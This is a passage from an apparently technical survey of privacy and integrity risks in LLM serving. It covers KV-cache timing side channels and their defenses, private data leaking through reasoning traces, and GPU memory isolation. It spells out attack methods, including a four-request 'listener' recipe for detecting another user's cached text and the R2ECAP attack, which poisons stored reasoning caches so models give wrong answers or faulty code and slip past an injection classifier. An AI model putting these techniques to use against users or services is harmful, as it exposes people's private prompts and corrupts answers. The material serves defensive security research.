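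OptiLeak (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reads the same order and uses reinforcement learning to make better guesses. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran OptiLeak on an SGLang server along with two timing attacks, EarlyBird and InputSnatch. EarlyBird guesses one token at a time, and InputSnatch guesses the fields of a known template, here a patient's name and condition. The table shows how often each attack found its target without a defense.

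| Attack | What the attacker reads | DeepSeek-14B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyBird | Time to the first token | 92.4% | 33.4% | 6.2% |
| InputSnatch | Time to the first token | 59.4% | 34.2% | 0% |
| OptiLeak | Order of the replies | 68.8% | 81.8% | 67.6% |

The timing attacks got weaker on smaller models, where a cache hit saves less time. OptiLeak did not, because a small saving changes the order of replies as reliably as a large one. Its success rates are for individual token positions, with up to 10,000 candidates for each, so it would recover a whole name less often. For each position, Yan and Zhang ran only the group of up to 50 candidates that contained the right token. Their server also processed one request at a time and scheduled requests by longest prefix match. Engines admit requests in order of arrival by default, so an attack on the order of replies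 can work only if the operator has changed that setting.

### Cache salts and the boundaries of a shared cache

A cache salt stops all of these attacks between users with different salts, because Ben's guess then misses the cache even if it matches Ana's text exactly. Ana's salt has to be secret, or Ben could send it with his guess. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes KVGov, a defense that computes the salt in 1.6 microseconds from the user's identity and a key that only the server knows.

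vLLM adds no salt unless the request contains one. The reason is the reuse that salts give up. Ana can still reuse her own earlier messages, which *Governing the KV Cache* considers the largest source of cache hits overall. What she loses is reuse between users. Pennas and colleagues cite an earlier finding that up to 30 percent of requests in real datasets share a prefix with another user's request.

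The delay from separating users' caches depends on the load. Yan and Zhang sent ordinary public prompts to a 14-billion-parameter model, and separate caches raised the median time to the first token by 44 to 46 percent. In another test, 64 tenants used the same sensitive prefix on an 8-billion-parameter model. At 8 requests per second, separation made almost no difference. At 16, near the server's limit, the first token took 0.54 seconds with a shared cache and 1.86 seconds with separate ones, which made the server process the same text repeatedly.

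*Governing the KV Cache* suggests adding the salt later, at the first block that contains private text, so that everyone could share the company's instructions. For a prompt with 2,000 common tokens and 119 private ones, it estimates this would keep 93 percent of the time saved by full sharing. With 1,500 common tokens, the figure falls to 63 percent. Both figures are calculated from the A100 measurements, not tested directly. vLLM's salt works only from the first block, and someone would also have to decide where the private text begins. Ben could still find out whether anyone had recently used a particular template. That matters little for a popular assistant, but more for a law firm's standard letter about a merger.

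According to Sun and Xiao, as of October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the hosting company Fireworks AI state in their documentation that they share caches only within one organization, workspace or account. Fireworks and vLLM give timing attacks as the reason for limiting cache sharing.

These limits stop Ben from testing guesses about Ana if each is a direct customer, but not if both use a reseller that has one account for all its clients. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Xiao and four colleagues, 2026) reports services that merge their clients' identities in this way, and *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports similar observations. The provider can't fix this alone because it can't tell which requests are Ana's. The reseller has to send a different key for each client, and the provider has to use that key as a salt.

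A service can also drop the salt internally. Sun and Xiao cite research on a storage layer that several engines shared and whose keys omitted the salt. Guessed prompts could again produce cache hits there, even though every engine applied its salt correctly.

### Sharing selectively and hiding the hits

Several research systems try to preserve more of the cache reuse. SafeKV (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats every new block as private until a detector clears it. Blocks the detector wrongly clears are exposed, and blocks it marks as sensitive can't be reused between users, even users entitled to the text. In Yan and Zhang's tests, SafeKV reduced the three attacks to at most 2 percent, but with the 64 tenants at 16 requests per second it was almost as slow as separate caches.

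CacheSolidarity protects prompts without inspecting their content. It records an owner for each block and lets another user's request hit the block once, then flags the block and cuts later hits short. This interrupts an attacker who reconstructs a prompt through many guesses. Its Activator component turns the protection on only when response times differ enough to tell hits from misses. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70 percent more reuse and 30 percent lower latency than with a separate cache for each user.

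KVGov relies on salts and adds audits, a filter for personal data and optional random delays. *Governing the KV Cache* tested the defense only in simulation, where every attack succeeded without it and none succeeded with it. The paper calls these figures analytic controls. They follow from the assumption that different salts never produce the same key, and are not evidence of how a deployed system behaves.

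Mirage keeps the cache shared and hides the hits instead. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive prefix, such as the clinic's form up to the patient number. Each new continuation adds 1 to a score, and the score decays by 0.5 percent per second. By default, the first continuation passes without delay, and a second one soon afterwards locks the prefix for that user. While the lock is on, software between the engine and the user holds back every reply under the prefix. If the first token is ready at time t, the user gets it at

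max(t, Q),

where Q is a high estimate of how long a miss would take, based on the slowest 3 percent of recent misses and a safety margin. Mirage delays all later tokens of the reply by the same amount, so they don't arrive in a telltale burst. Meanwhile the accelerator continues with other work.

With Mirage in place, each of the three attacks in the table succeeded at most 0.4 percent of the time. A classifier given 20 measurements of each guess reached an AUC of only 0.53.

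| Defense | What the design assumes the attacker can observe | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeKV | The time to the first token of their own requests | No reuse between users for text marked as sensitive |
| CacheSolidarity | Which parts of their own requests hit or miss | No further reuse between users for flagged text |
| KVGov | The time to the first token of their own requests | No reuse between users, or an estimated 7 percent or more of the saving with a later salt |
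| Mirage | The timing of every token in their own replies | About 418 ms instead of 150 ms to the first token on a locked prefix, in one test |

Mirage's published formula suggests that ordinary users would often face this delay. The threshold is exactly 1, and the score never quite decays to zero, so a doctor's second, different question about the same record would lock the prefix however long the doctor waited. Each new turn of a conversation is also a new continuation. Yan and Zhang's figure of 150 milliseconds, which includes no delay, comes from a first visit.

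### How one hit moves the whole queue

All four designs concentrate on the request that contains the guess. Sun and Xiao studied how a cache hit affects the requests queued behind it. The engine moves on to the next request sooner after a hit, so every request behind it starts and finishes earlier by the full amount of time saved. On an NVIDIA L40S with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

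Ben can send those requests himself. Sun and Xiao call them listeners. They contain random text, ask for one token of output and include none of the text that Ben is asking about.

By choosing their lengths, he can make a tiny saving visible. Suppose the engine processes at most 2,048 tokens per step, and Ben wants to know whether one 16-token block is in the cache. He sends four requests a few milliseconds apart:

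1. A filler of 4,096 new tokens, which keeps the engine busy for two steps while the others line up.
2. The guess, consisting of the 16 tokens in question and 100 new ones.
3. A listener of 1,948 tokens.
4. A listener of 2,048 tokens.

If the block is cached, the guess needs only 100 tokens of work. The guess and the first listener then total exactly 2,048 tokens, and both finish in the third step. If the block is not cached, the guess needs 116 tokens, so the last 16 tokens of the listener no longer fit and its reply has to wait for the fourth step. In Sun and Xiao's experiments, the first listener's reply came about 153 milliseconds after the filler's when the block was cached and 304 to 309 milliseconds after it when the block was not. The extra step turned a saving of about a millisecond into a difference of about 150 milliseconds.

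The one-shot advantage measures the attacker's success. It is the probability that the attacker answers "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of the same answer when it isn't. Answering at random gives 0, and perfect knowledge gives 1. The four requests reached 0.985 to 0.989 with a single guess. In a similar test with one cached block, the timing of the guess itself gave an advantage of 0.07.

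On a busy server, other users' requests take up part of each step, so Ben can't predict when a reply should arrive. He sends a longer burst, with short listeners before and after the guess. Replies to listeners that finish in the same step arrive together in a clump. The clumps before the guess show how many of his tokens fit into a step. If the guess misses, its tokens use up some of that room, and the next clump ends that many tokens earlier. Sun and Xiao used a burst of 20 requests to read a text of 4,096 tokens, 52 for 1,024 tokens and 176 for 256 tokens. Shorter texts took more requests because they cause a smaller shift, which requires shorter listeners. Each burst contained roughly 17,000 to 22,000 input tokens.

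Sun and Xiao replayed a public record of real traffic as background load on one vLLM server. At up to half the server's capacity, or 2 to 3 other requests per second, a single guess reached an advantage of 0.98 to 1.00 for all three lengths. These figures come from the second and third of three runs. In the first run, the bursts lacked a filler at the end, and the advantage for 256-token texts was between 0.50 and 0.94. The third run repeated the second with the same design and parameters, so it is unlikely that Sun and Xiao tuned the attack to the data.

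At a quarter and half of capacity, the response time of the guess itself revealed almost nothing about a 1,024-token text, with an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19. This agrees with the measurements by Pennas and colleagues but undermines the conclusion that load closes the channel. It is also a problem for the Activator, which could leave the protection off on a server where listeners still work.

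The attack needs a short window in which nobody else's request enters the queue. If other requests arrive at random at a rate λ, a window of length w stays clear with probability e^(−λw). At 2.27 requests per second and a window of 98 milliseconds, that is 80 percent. The attack succeeded more often than this because a request that enters during the window often doesn't disrupt it. Ben has to send about 50 requests in under a tenth of a second. If a provider applies its per-minute limit second by second, he would need an allowance of about 3,000 requests per minute, or several accounts.

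Larger deployments are harder to read.

| Server | Length of the text | Advantage at a quarter of capacity | Advantage at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One L40S, 8B model | 256 to 4,096 tokens | At least 0.98 | At least 0.98 |
| Two L40S servers, requests routed to cached text | 1,024 tokens | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Four L40S servers, requests routed to cached text | 1,024 tokens | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four L40S servers, requests routed in rotation | 1,024 tokens | 0.02 | 0.11 |
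| One H100, 8B model | 4,096 tokens | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, 70B model | 4,096 tokens | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Routing requests in rotation is a partial defense because Ben's guess usually reaches a server that never processed Ana's text. Honest users lose reuse for the same reason. If Ben sends one guess to each of the four servers, the advantage rises again to between 0.34 and 0.41. On a single L40S at three quarters of capacity, the attack got weaker because the server had already evicted Ana's text to free memory.

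A reported hit is more likely to be correct if the guess was likely to begin with. Up to half of capacity, the attack wrongly reported a hit in 1 of 782 trials. Allowing for sampling error, Sun and Xiao calculate that a reported hit is correct at least 62 percent of the time if one candidate in 100 is cached, and at least 14 percent of the time if one in 1,000 is. Ben can confirm a likely guess, but testing a long list of unlikely ones would give him many false hits.

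In one realistic test, a victim asked questions of an assistant that looks up passages from Wikipedia articles. The attacker knew when the victim asked and had four candidate passages. The attacker identified the passage the assistant retrieved first in 97 percent of cases on an idle server and 85 percent at half capacity, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Sun and Xiao did not test any commercial service, and they don't know the step size or routing such services use. Under load, their method can only confirm whole texts, not reconstruct them.

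Random delays would have to be long to stop the listeners. KVGov's optional noise, with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, defeated the timing version of PromptPeek in KVGov's simulation. Against listeners on an idle server, the same noise left their advantage above 0.98 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more, because Ben can average over many replies. Cutting that advantage to 0.1 required average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds on every response, depending on the length of the hit. Averaging doesn't weaken KVGov's salts, because the salts prevent the hit.

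When a defense shares only some cached text between users, they can still detect the text it shares. Sun and Xiao detected the first hit that CacheSolidarity permits with an advantage of about 0.98. CacheSolidarity's flags also leak information. When Ana's request hits a block that belongs to someone else, it leaves a flag that shortens Ben's next hit on the same text, so Ben can infer what Ana did with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. These tests kept the protection on all the time because the public code lacks the Activator. They also included a one-line fix for a bug that left old flags on reused blocks.

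### Whether Mirage's proof covers listeners

Mirage comes with a mathematical guarantee, so it might seem to escape these results. The guarantee concerns the record of a single reply, which consists of the time to its first token and the gaps between later tokens. Yan and Zhang make three assumptions:

- The prefix is locked.
- Once the attacker knows when the first token arrived, the gaps reveal nothing more about whether the guess hit.
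- The distributions of first-token times for hits and misses differ by at most δ in total variation distance.

It follows that no test on the record can have an advantage above δ. They estimate δ at about 0.06.

Sun and Xiao's attacker needs only one guess. By default, Mirage doesn't delay the first continuation a user tries, so the prefix isn't locked and the guarantee doesn't apply. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that they don't hide everything about these early guesses. Their argument that an attacker must try many continuations applies to reconstructing an unknown secret. A provider can set Mirage to delay the first continuation too, but in Yan and Zhang's test this increased the time for every user's first visit to a sensitive prefix from about 150 milliseconds to 417.

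Even with the prefix locked, Mirage's guarantee covers only the reply to the guess, so its proof can be correct without covering an attacker who uses listeners. Mirage deliberately leaves the engine's schedule unchanged, so a hit still moves the listeners forward. Because the listeners begin with unrelated text, they don't fall under the locked prefix, and their replies go out as soon as they are ready. Sun and Xiao tested an idealized defense, though not Mirage itself, that makes the reply to the guess look exactly like a miss and leaves scheduling unchanged. The listeners still gave the attacker an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang.

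Mirage might do better if the provider treats everything sent to one service as sensitive, so that the listeners also count as continuations of a locked prefix. Mirage would then delay their replies and shuffle those that arrive close together, which would make the clumps harder to read. But a listener that has waited in a long queue may already be later than Q. In that case, Mirage would add little delay beyond the short hold it uses for shuffling, and the release time would still depend on whether the guess hit. Neither paper reports testing this configuration.

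### The limit on hidden sharing

Sun and Xiao's definition of leakage can also judge a whole service against any attacker of this kind. Take a workload W, which is all the requests that all accounts send while the cache can still hold them. Let a be the victim's account and O any group of other accounts. W′ is the same workload with fresh random text of equal length in place of every text that a shares with others. A system is (β, ε)-secure if, for every such choice,

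TV(what O observes in W, what O observes in W′) ≤ ε,

where TV is the total variation distance and β is the rate limit on O's accounts taken together. Because O observes every reply to its accounts, the definition covers listeners, which a measurement of the guessed request alone would miss. It also covers an attacker who spreads requests over several accounts.

The definition excludes leaks through Ana's own behavior. For example, if an alarming answer makes her send a longer follow-up, the server gets busier and Ben may notice. No cache design could prevent that, so under the definition Ana's later requests can depend on when replies arrive but not on what they contain.

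From this definition, Sun and Xiao derive a limit on what any hidden form of sharing can offer. Suppose k other accounts have sent a text x, and Ben, as an honest user, would benefit from finding it in the cache. Replace x with random text in one of those accounts. By the definition, this changes what Ben observes by at most ε. After k replacements, nobody else has sent x, and the total change is at most kε. If Ben's benefit can vary over a range R, the average benefit he gets from the others' copies is therefore at most

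R · k · ε.

If the benefit is a shorter wait, capped at one second, and five other accounts have sent the text, a system that leaks at most ε = 0.001 saves Ben no more than 5 milliseconds on average. A cache hit of 1,024 tokens saves 68 milliseconds on the L40S, so giving Ben the whole saving requires ε to be at least 0.0136.

That is far below the 0.98 that the attack achieves, so the bound allows designs that share the cache but leak much less than today's engines. The bound is also weak for very popular text. If thousands of accounts use the same instructions, kε can exceed 1 even for a small ε, as expected, since the instructions would be in the cache with or without Ana. The bound is strictest at zero leakage, where users gain nothing from one another's text.

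Sun and Xiao describe an engine that skips processing cached text but releases every reply when it would have been ready if accounts didn't share a cache. They prove that this leaks nothing on a single server if the release times are exact and each answer is independent of the rest of the batch. The accelerator sits idle for the time saved. But the provider knows only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to extend every step that might contain a cache hit. Sun and Xiao estimate that on a fully loaded server, these pauses would use up the saving from one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

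Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for each trust domain, with the key supplied by whichever layer can identify the boundaries between domains. A provider that shares text across domains would make that sharing optional and tell customers what it can reveal.

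## Keeping reasoning traces separate

Separate salts stop Ben from testing guesses about Ana's prompt. But before the model explains her letter, it may write 3,000 tokens of reasoning that she never sees.

This reasoning can repeat the letter, so it needs at least the same protection. It also influences the answer, so an attacker who changes the reasoning can mislead Ana without touching her prompt. Services often hide or discard the reasoning, so checking only the prompt and the answer can miss a leak or a change to the reasoning.

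### Private data in the trace

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025) gave models the profiles of invented people, each with 26 details such as age and health conditions. The model was given a task, such as booking a restaurant table, and asked about one detail, which it was supposed to share only if the task required it. It was also told to write placeholders instead of real details in its reasoning. Eight reasoning models mostly did not follow this last instruction. Between 19 and 78 percent of their traces contained private data, and at most 5.4 percent contained a placeholder.

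Green and colleagues read 100 leaking traces and attributed about three quarters of the leaks to simple recollection. For example, when asked for the user's age, the model writes the age in its trace before reasoning about whether to share it. When they raised the length of the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of answers without an inappropriate disclosure rose by 9.9 percentage points, but the share of traces that used private data rose by 12.4 points.

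On average, 5.6 percent of final answers included some reasoning, and for one model it was 26.4 percent. The researchers also ended the prompt with an instruction to repeat the reasoning. In 24.7 percent of cases, this revealed at least one private detail that a similar attack on the system prompt did not. Such leaks can happen even when the accelerator works correctly. If Ana's assistant deals with a restaurant for her, the restaurant can learn her diagnosis from a reply that contains stray reasoning.

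Green and colleagues tested only open models, mostly with single questions about synthetic profiles. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) later found the same problem when it tested four model families on protected records about third parties. In 3 to 49 percent of complete replies, protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. With reasoning turned on, the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked protected information fell from 55 to 42 percent, so a test of answers alone would have recorded an improvement. But 65 percent of its replies leaked protected information in the answer, the trace or both.

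*Loose Lips* (2026) found that Qwen's reasoning models leaked more than their non-reasoning counterparts in conversations between agents. Based on one pair of 4-billion-parameter models, the paper concluded that the reasoning mode alone doesn't determine how much leaks.

Evidence is mixed on whether telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning works. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM*, it made no significant difference for any model. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) reports large reductions with little loss of usefulness. Prompts worked best on the most capable models, while weaker ones needed fine-tuning. Both results could be right, since the models named in the first paper's reasoning results have only 7 to 32 billion parameters.

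A service can also edit the trace. Green and colleagues stopped each model after its reasoning, replaced the private details with placeholders, and then let the model answer. On average, this raised the privacy score of the answers by 3.1 points and lowered their usefulness by 8.1 points. Privacy didn't change for two models, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, because they took the details from the unedited prompt.

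Filters for finished traces have weaknesses too. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared fixed rules, small classifiers and language models acting as judges, and found that none was always best. A filter that searches for a record's exact words would also miss a translation, and most models in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM* reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records.

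Reasoning summaries can leak confidential information even when users can't see the raw trace. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password in its answers but often did in the reasoning summaries that Google's interface returned. Summaries therefore need the same checks as answers.

### What remains after the service deletes the reasoning

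Even if the service deletes Ana's trace as soon as the answer is complete, the cached keys and values of the answer can still carry the trace's influence.

Let xᵢ be the embedding of token i. In the first layer, the token's key and value depend only on xᵢ and the token's position. The layer then produces

hᵢ = g(xᵢ, Σ α(i, j) vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all positions j up to i, α(i, j) is the attention weight, vⱼ is the value vector, and g stands for the calculations that the layer performs on each position separately. The second layer computes its key and value for token i from hᵢ. Since hᵢ contains the sum, this key and value depend on every token up to i, and the same holds in all deeper layers.

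A toy model with three tokens shows the effect. Its vectors are single numbers, attention weights all positions equally, and each layer adds the attention result to its input. Ana's question is 3, the reasoning is 9 and the answer is 6. The first layer produces 6 + (3 + 9 + 6)/3 = 12 for the answer, which the second layer stores.

| What the engine does | Number stored for the answer in layer 2 |
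|---|---|
| Computes the answer after the reasoning 9 | 12 |
| Computes the same answer after different reasoning, 0 | 9 |
| Computes it after the reasoning 9, then deletes the reasoning's own entries | 12 |
| Recomputes it with no reasoning before it | 10.5 |

Deleting the reasoning's entries stops later tokens from reading them directly. But those tokens still read the 12, which would have been 9 if the reasoning had been different.

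To remove the deleted reasoning's influence from the cache, the engine has to recompute the cached vectors for every token that came after it. This doesn't change the words of the answer, which the model generated with the reasoning in its context. If someone manipulated the reasoning, the answer may still be wrong.

An exact prefix cache forces this recomputation, because deleting text changes the cache keys of all later blocks. If Ana asks a follow-up question and the service leaves out the 3,000 tokens of reasoning, only the 62 full blocks of her original prompt can match. The engine has to process the rest again, including the model's earlier answer. Similarly, *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, says that when the service drops a block of reasoning under certain rules, the cached prefix changes from that point on. *KV-LTM* points out that recomputation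 is not guaranteed when a system moves or combines cached segments.

This influence doesn't necessarily leave a readable copy. *Random Attention* (2026) planted a four-digit number in reasoning traces and asked for it 1,536 tokens later. By then, the number's own entries were gone from all but a chosen set of attention heads. When only the best single head of Qwen3-4B kept them, the model reproduced the number in 3 percent of trials, so the tokens in between can't have carried much of it. But those tokens were unrelated to the number. According to the same paper, real traces restate values still in use, so deleting one passage can leave several copies in others.

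### Poisoning a shared store of reasoning

Some research systems deliberately reuse the cached state of reasoning. *ReasonCache* (2025) found that models often repeat similar steps and proposed sharing KV blocks between those steps to save memory. Log-augmented generation (LAG) stores earlier responses so that the model can build on past work. It discards the early reasoning and saves only the cache of the final response, which the engine computed with that reasoning in context. For a new question, it retrieves the most similar responses and puts their caches before the question.

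*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) presents R2ECAP, an attack on this kind of system. Say Ben wants the system to give a certain wrong answer to a question that Ana will ask. He can send messages, read the visible responses and decide which of them go into the store. He knows roughly how the system works but has no access to the model's weights or the store's contents.

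Over several rounds, Ben gets the model to write misleading reasoning that changes one of the question's conditions so that the wrong answer seems to follow. The model then writes a normal-looking response that states this answer without the argument for it. A safety check inspects the response, and the system stores the response's cache and discards the reasoning. When Ana asks her question, the system retrieves Ben's response and continues from its cached state.

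Zhu and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on two sets of programming tasks, MBPP and BigCodeBench. In the exact-query tests, the attacker knew the victim's question word for word. In the cross-query tests, the attacker prepared responses to other questions from the same group. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer or wrote code with the chosen fault.

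| Model | Exact query: GPQA | Exact query: MBPP | Exact query: BigCodeBench | Cross-query: GPQA | Cross-query: MBPP | Cross-query: BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 73% | 57% | 61% | 24% | 44% | 28% |
| GLM-4-9B | 79% | 71% | 77% | 22% | 46% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 40% | 67% | 20% | 37% | 22% |

The exact-query results were higher than HijackKV's in eight of nine comparisons, although HijackKV needs the model's weights. Zhu and colleagues limited HijackKV to 200 search steps, so more computing time might narrow the gap.

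The cross-query results for GPQA are weak evidence because a model guessing at random among the four options would pick the attacker's option 25 percent of the time. The programming results are more convincing because a model seldom introduces a specific fault by chance. For example, one group of tasks required the code to add numbers where it should have multiplied them.

The stored response also contains the wrong answer, so the deleted reasoning is only part of what misleads the model. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues computed the cache of the same response with and without the reasoning before it. The cache computed with the reasoning misled every model more often on every set of tasks, especially in programming.

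A second experiment removed the wrong answer from the stored text. Pairs of deleted traces differed only in the value they argued for, and the remaining text was identical and named neither value. In 83 of 96 pairs, the difference in the cache moved Qwen2.5-7B toward the value in the deleted trace. On average, it roughly doubled the odds of one value relative to the other. The experiment measured the model's preference between two values, not how often it would have written the wrong one, but it is still good evidence that specific content from deleted reasoning survives in the cache.

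The safety check, a classifier trained to detect prompt injection, flagged only 1 percent of the stored responses. The responses contain wrong answers and faulty code rather than the malicious instructions the classifier looks for, which helps explain the low rate. A check that ran the code might have caught many of these responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest inspecting everything that contributed to the cache, including the prompt and the discarded reasoning, but they didn't test this.

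Zhu and colleagues attack a design in which a user can save a response for later users to retrieve. The attacker and victim can therefore be different people, which makes this a cross-user injection. The experiments didn't involve separate accounts. They built the store in advance from the attacker's responses and then put the test questions to the model. In a real service, honest users' responses would compete for the three places the system fills for each question.

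There is also no evidence that commercial services reuse cached reasoning this way. The systems that Zhu and colleagues cite for doing so are all research projects. An ordinary prefix cache doesn't have this problem, because Ana's request would match Ben's blocks only if it began with his whole conversation, including his misleading reasoning.

The remedies for HijackKV would also help here. A company could keep a separate store for each trust domain, or recompute each response without the reasoning before storing it. Recomputation would require one prefill per stored response and would not correct a wrong answer in the text.

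### Labelled, encrypted and signed reasoning

Providers can control the text of a trace more easily than its influence on the cache. The operator of an open model receives the raw reasoning and has to remove it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the response format of its open models labels the reasoning, and warns operators not to show it to end users because it can contain harmful content or reveal the operator's instructions. Like the role markers in a prompt, these labels work only if the model uses them correctly. If a model keeps reasoning after the end marker, as DeepSeek-R1 did in some of Green and colleagues' tests, a filter that relies on the marker lets that text through.

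Closed services don't show customers the raw reasoning, but the model may need it again, for instance after a tool returns a result. The provider can store the reasoning on its own servers, or send it in encrypted form to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. OpenAI uses the second method when a customer chooses not to store responses. Anthropic attaches a field called a signature to every block of reasoning. This field contains the full reasoning in encrypted form, and the service also uses it to verify that Claude wrote the block. Customers can read at most a summary written by a different model.

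If Ben gets hold of an encrypted block, perhaps from an application's logs, he can't read it but may still be able to use it. In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green reports that he couldn't read the fields in such blocks or usefully alter them. He then asked whether a service would accept a block in the wrong session or even from a different account.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), by the security company Snyk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not tie encrypted reasoning blocks to the conversations they came from and appeared to use a single global key to authenticate all of them. The research summary, quoted in Willison's blog post of the same title (2026), reports that blocks were replayed across sessions, users and models. The researchers used such replays to recover hidden reasoning as plain text, so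 anyone who obtained another user's encrypted block might have been able to learn what it contained.

The documentation of OpenAI and Anthropic, as of November 2026, describes several checks on where customers can reuse a block.

| What has changed since the model wrote the reasoning | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has edited the earlier conversation | GPT-6.2 and later: the service removes the reasoning | Seven recent models: the block fails a check, and the service can reject the request |
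| The request comes from another account | The service removes reasoning from another organization | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2: the block works only in its original account or a linked one |
| The request comes from another end user of the same account | GPT-6.2 and later: the service removes the reasoning if the application sends a different user identifier | The check on the earlier conversation applies if the two users' conversations differ |

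OpenAI describes these removals as a safeguard against distillation, or training another model on the reasoning. They also protect users, but not completely. If a reseller sends no user identifiers, OpenAI's check treats Ana and Ben as the same person. Claude Opus 5.5 checks the earlier conversation, but it isn't on Anthropic's list of models whose reasoning blocks work only in one account.

OpenAI's check also lets an application delete whole messages from the history if it leaves the rest unedited. Suppose Ana asks the application to forget her letter, and the application deletes the message containing it. The encrypted reasoning that quotes the letter can stay in the history, and nobody running the application can read it. Models before GPT-5.6 ignored reasoning from earlier turns by default, but the GPT-5.6 models use it when it is available, and recent Claude models also keep it. To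 honor Ana's request, the application also has to delete the reasoning that followed the letter.

A valid signature proves that the provider's model generated the reasoning and that nobody has changed it since. With the newer checks, it can also prove that the block belongs to this conversation or account. It can't show that the reasoning is true or harmless. If the hidden sentence in Ana's letter leads the model to conclude that her results are fine, the service will sign that reasoning like any other, and the model may rely on it in the next turn.

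A signature also doesn't show that the accelerator kept users apart. In the test by Shi and colleagues, the model greeted Bob as Alice. If it had also written a trace about Alice, a signing service would have certified the trace as genuine, because the model did write it. Encryption doesn't help at this stage either, because the service has to decrypt the reasoning before the model can use it. From then on, the reasoning's attention keys and values are in the same pool of accelerator memory as those of other users.

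## Separate processes, containers and virtual machines

Ana's and Ben's data share a pool of accelerator memory because one engine serves them both. A provider can instead start a separate engine for each tenant and let the operating system keep the engines apart, as it does with any two programs.

The simplest boundary is the process, a running program with its own address space. When a process reads from an address, the hardware translates that address into a physical location using a table the operating system keeps for the process. The same address in another process normally maps to a different location, and Ana's engine normally has no address for Ben's memory. But the two engines may be able to open the same files, and both rely on the same operating system and GPU driver, the software that sends work to the chip.

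A container also gives the programs inside it their own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. Containers start quickly and use little memory because they share the host's operating system and driver. For the same reason, a flaw in either can expose every container on the machine.

A virtual machine runs its own operating system, usually with its own GPU driver. A program called a hypervisor divides the physical machine among the virtual ones. If Ben takes over the operating system in his virtual machine, he would still need to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or the shared hardware to reach Ana's.

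### Users inside one engine

Each of these boundaries surrounds the whole engine. If Ana and Ben use the same engine, a virtual machine around it protects them from programs outside, but it doesn't protect them from each other. Following a wrong entry in the block table doesn't cross a process boundary, because the table and all the blocks it lists belong to the same process.

vLLM's *Security*, a page of the project's documentation, gives another example. A client can send its own ID with an image so that vLLM doesn't have to hash the file. If one client uses the ID "scan-1" for Ana's X-ray and another uses it for Ben's holiday photo, vLLM creates a single cache entry and uses whichever image arrived first for both. Ben may then get an answer about Ana's X-ray, or Ana may get one about Ben's photo. The page tells clients to choose IDs that nobody can guess and recommends a cache salt as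 extra protection. But it describes the salt as part of the prefix cache's keys only, while colliding IDs also affect two caches that hold processed images.

Giving each tenant a separate engine helps only if tenants can't reach each other's engines by another route. vLLM loads files from its cache directory without checking their integrity, and some of the file formats can run code, so a tenant who can write to another engine's cache directory may be able to take over that engine. When an engine spans several machines, the traffic between them, including KV cache transfers, is unencrypted by default. If the machines form a cluster under Ray, a system for running programs on many computers, vLLM treats the whole cluster as one trust domain and by default copies the main server's passwords and access tokens to the other machines.

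An API key doesn't reliably keep Ben out of Ana's engine either. vLLM checks the key only on some endpoints and accepts inference requests without a key on others. Its documentation advises operators to put a proxy in front of the server that blocks every endpoint they don't need. A provider with one engine per tenant would need to do this for each engine and give each one a separate network and cache directory.

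### Sharing a chip between engines

Separate engines can still share a GPU, most simply by taking turns. According to *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, GPUs generally finish one program's kernel before starting another's, because kernels are short and interrupting them adds a lot of overhead. Only one tenant's data are in the compute units at any moment, but every tenant's weights and KV cache stay in the GPU's main memory.

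A GPU can also run kernels from several processes at once, for example with NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service. This makes better use of the chip when one tenant's kernels are too small to fill it. But the tenants then compete for memory bandwidth and on-chip caches, so they can slow each other down and may be able to measure the slowdown.

The third option is to give each tenant a whole device. The provider assigns the GPU to one virtual machine, and no other tenant's kernel runs on it until the current tenant leaves.

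| Arrangement | What tenants share on the chip | When the chip has to clear old data | Use of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | Main memory, and the compute units at different times | At every switch between tenants | Idle units during small kernels |
| Running concurrently | Main memory, bandwidth and caches at the same time | Whenever a compute unit passes to another tenant | Best for small kernels |
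| A whole device each | Nothing while a tenant has it | Once, before the next tenant | Idle whenever the tenant is |

When tenants take turns or run concurrently, keeping them separate depends on clearing the fast memory inside the compute units, which some vendors' chips didn't do.

### Data left in local memory

Each compute unit of a GPU has a small store called local memory, where a kernel keeps values that it uses repeatedly. In January 2024, Trail of Bits disclosed that GPUs from several vendors did not clear this memory when a kernel ended. Another process could then run a kernel that copied the leftover contents. Such a kernel needed fewer than ten lines of code and no special privileges, and the leak also worked between Docker containers.

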